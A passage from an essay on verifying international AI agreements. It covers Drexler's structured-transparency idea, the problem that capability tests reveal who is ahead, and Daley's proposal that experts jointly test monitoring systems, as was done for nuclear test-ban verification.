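Drexler proposes what he calls structured transparency, in which tests would confirm that each side's weapons stayed within agreed limits without revealing how they worked. The sensor at the missile factory did this for a single kind of missile. With AI it would be harder to confirm a limit without also revealing who was ahead, because a test showing that a model is below some level of ability also shows roughly how able it is. A pass or fail on a secret test would reveal less than a score.

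In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Each government can learn from talks what alarms the other, but neither can confirm through them that the other is describing its laboratories truthfully. Daley suggests that governments or independent experts begin by testing monitoring systems together, before negotiators commit to positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear explosions, and its methods later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. For AI, Daley wants short rounds of tests that experts can revise as the technology changes. The tests would measure how much each system detects, how much information it leaks and how early it warns.
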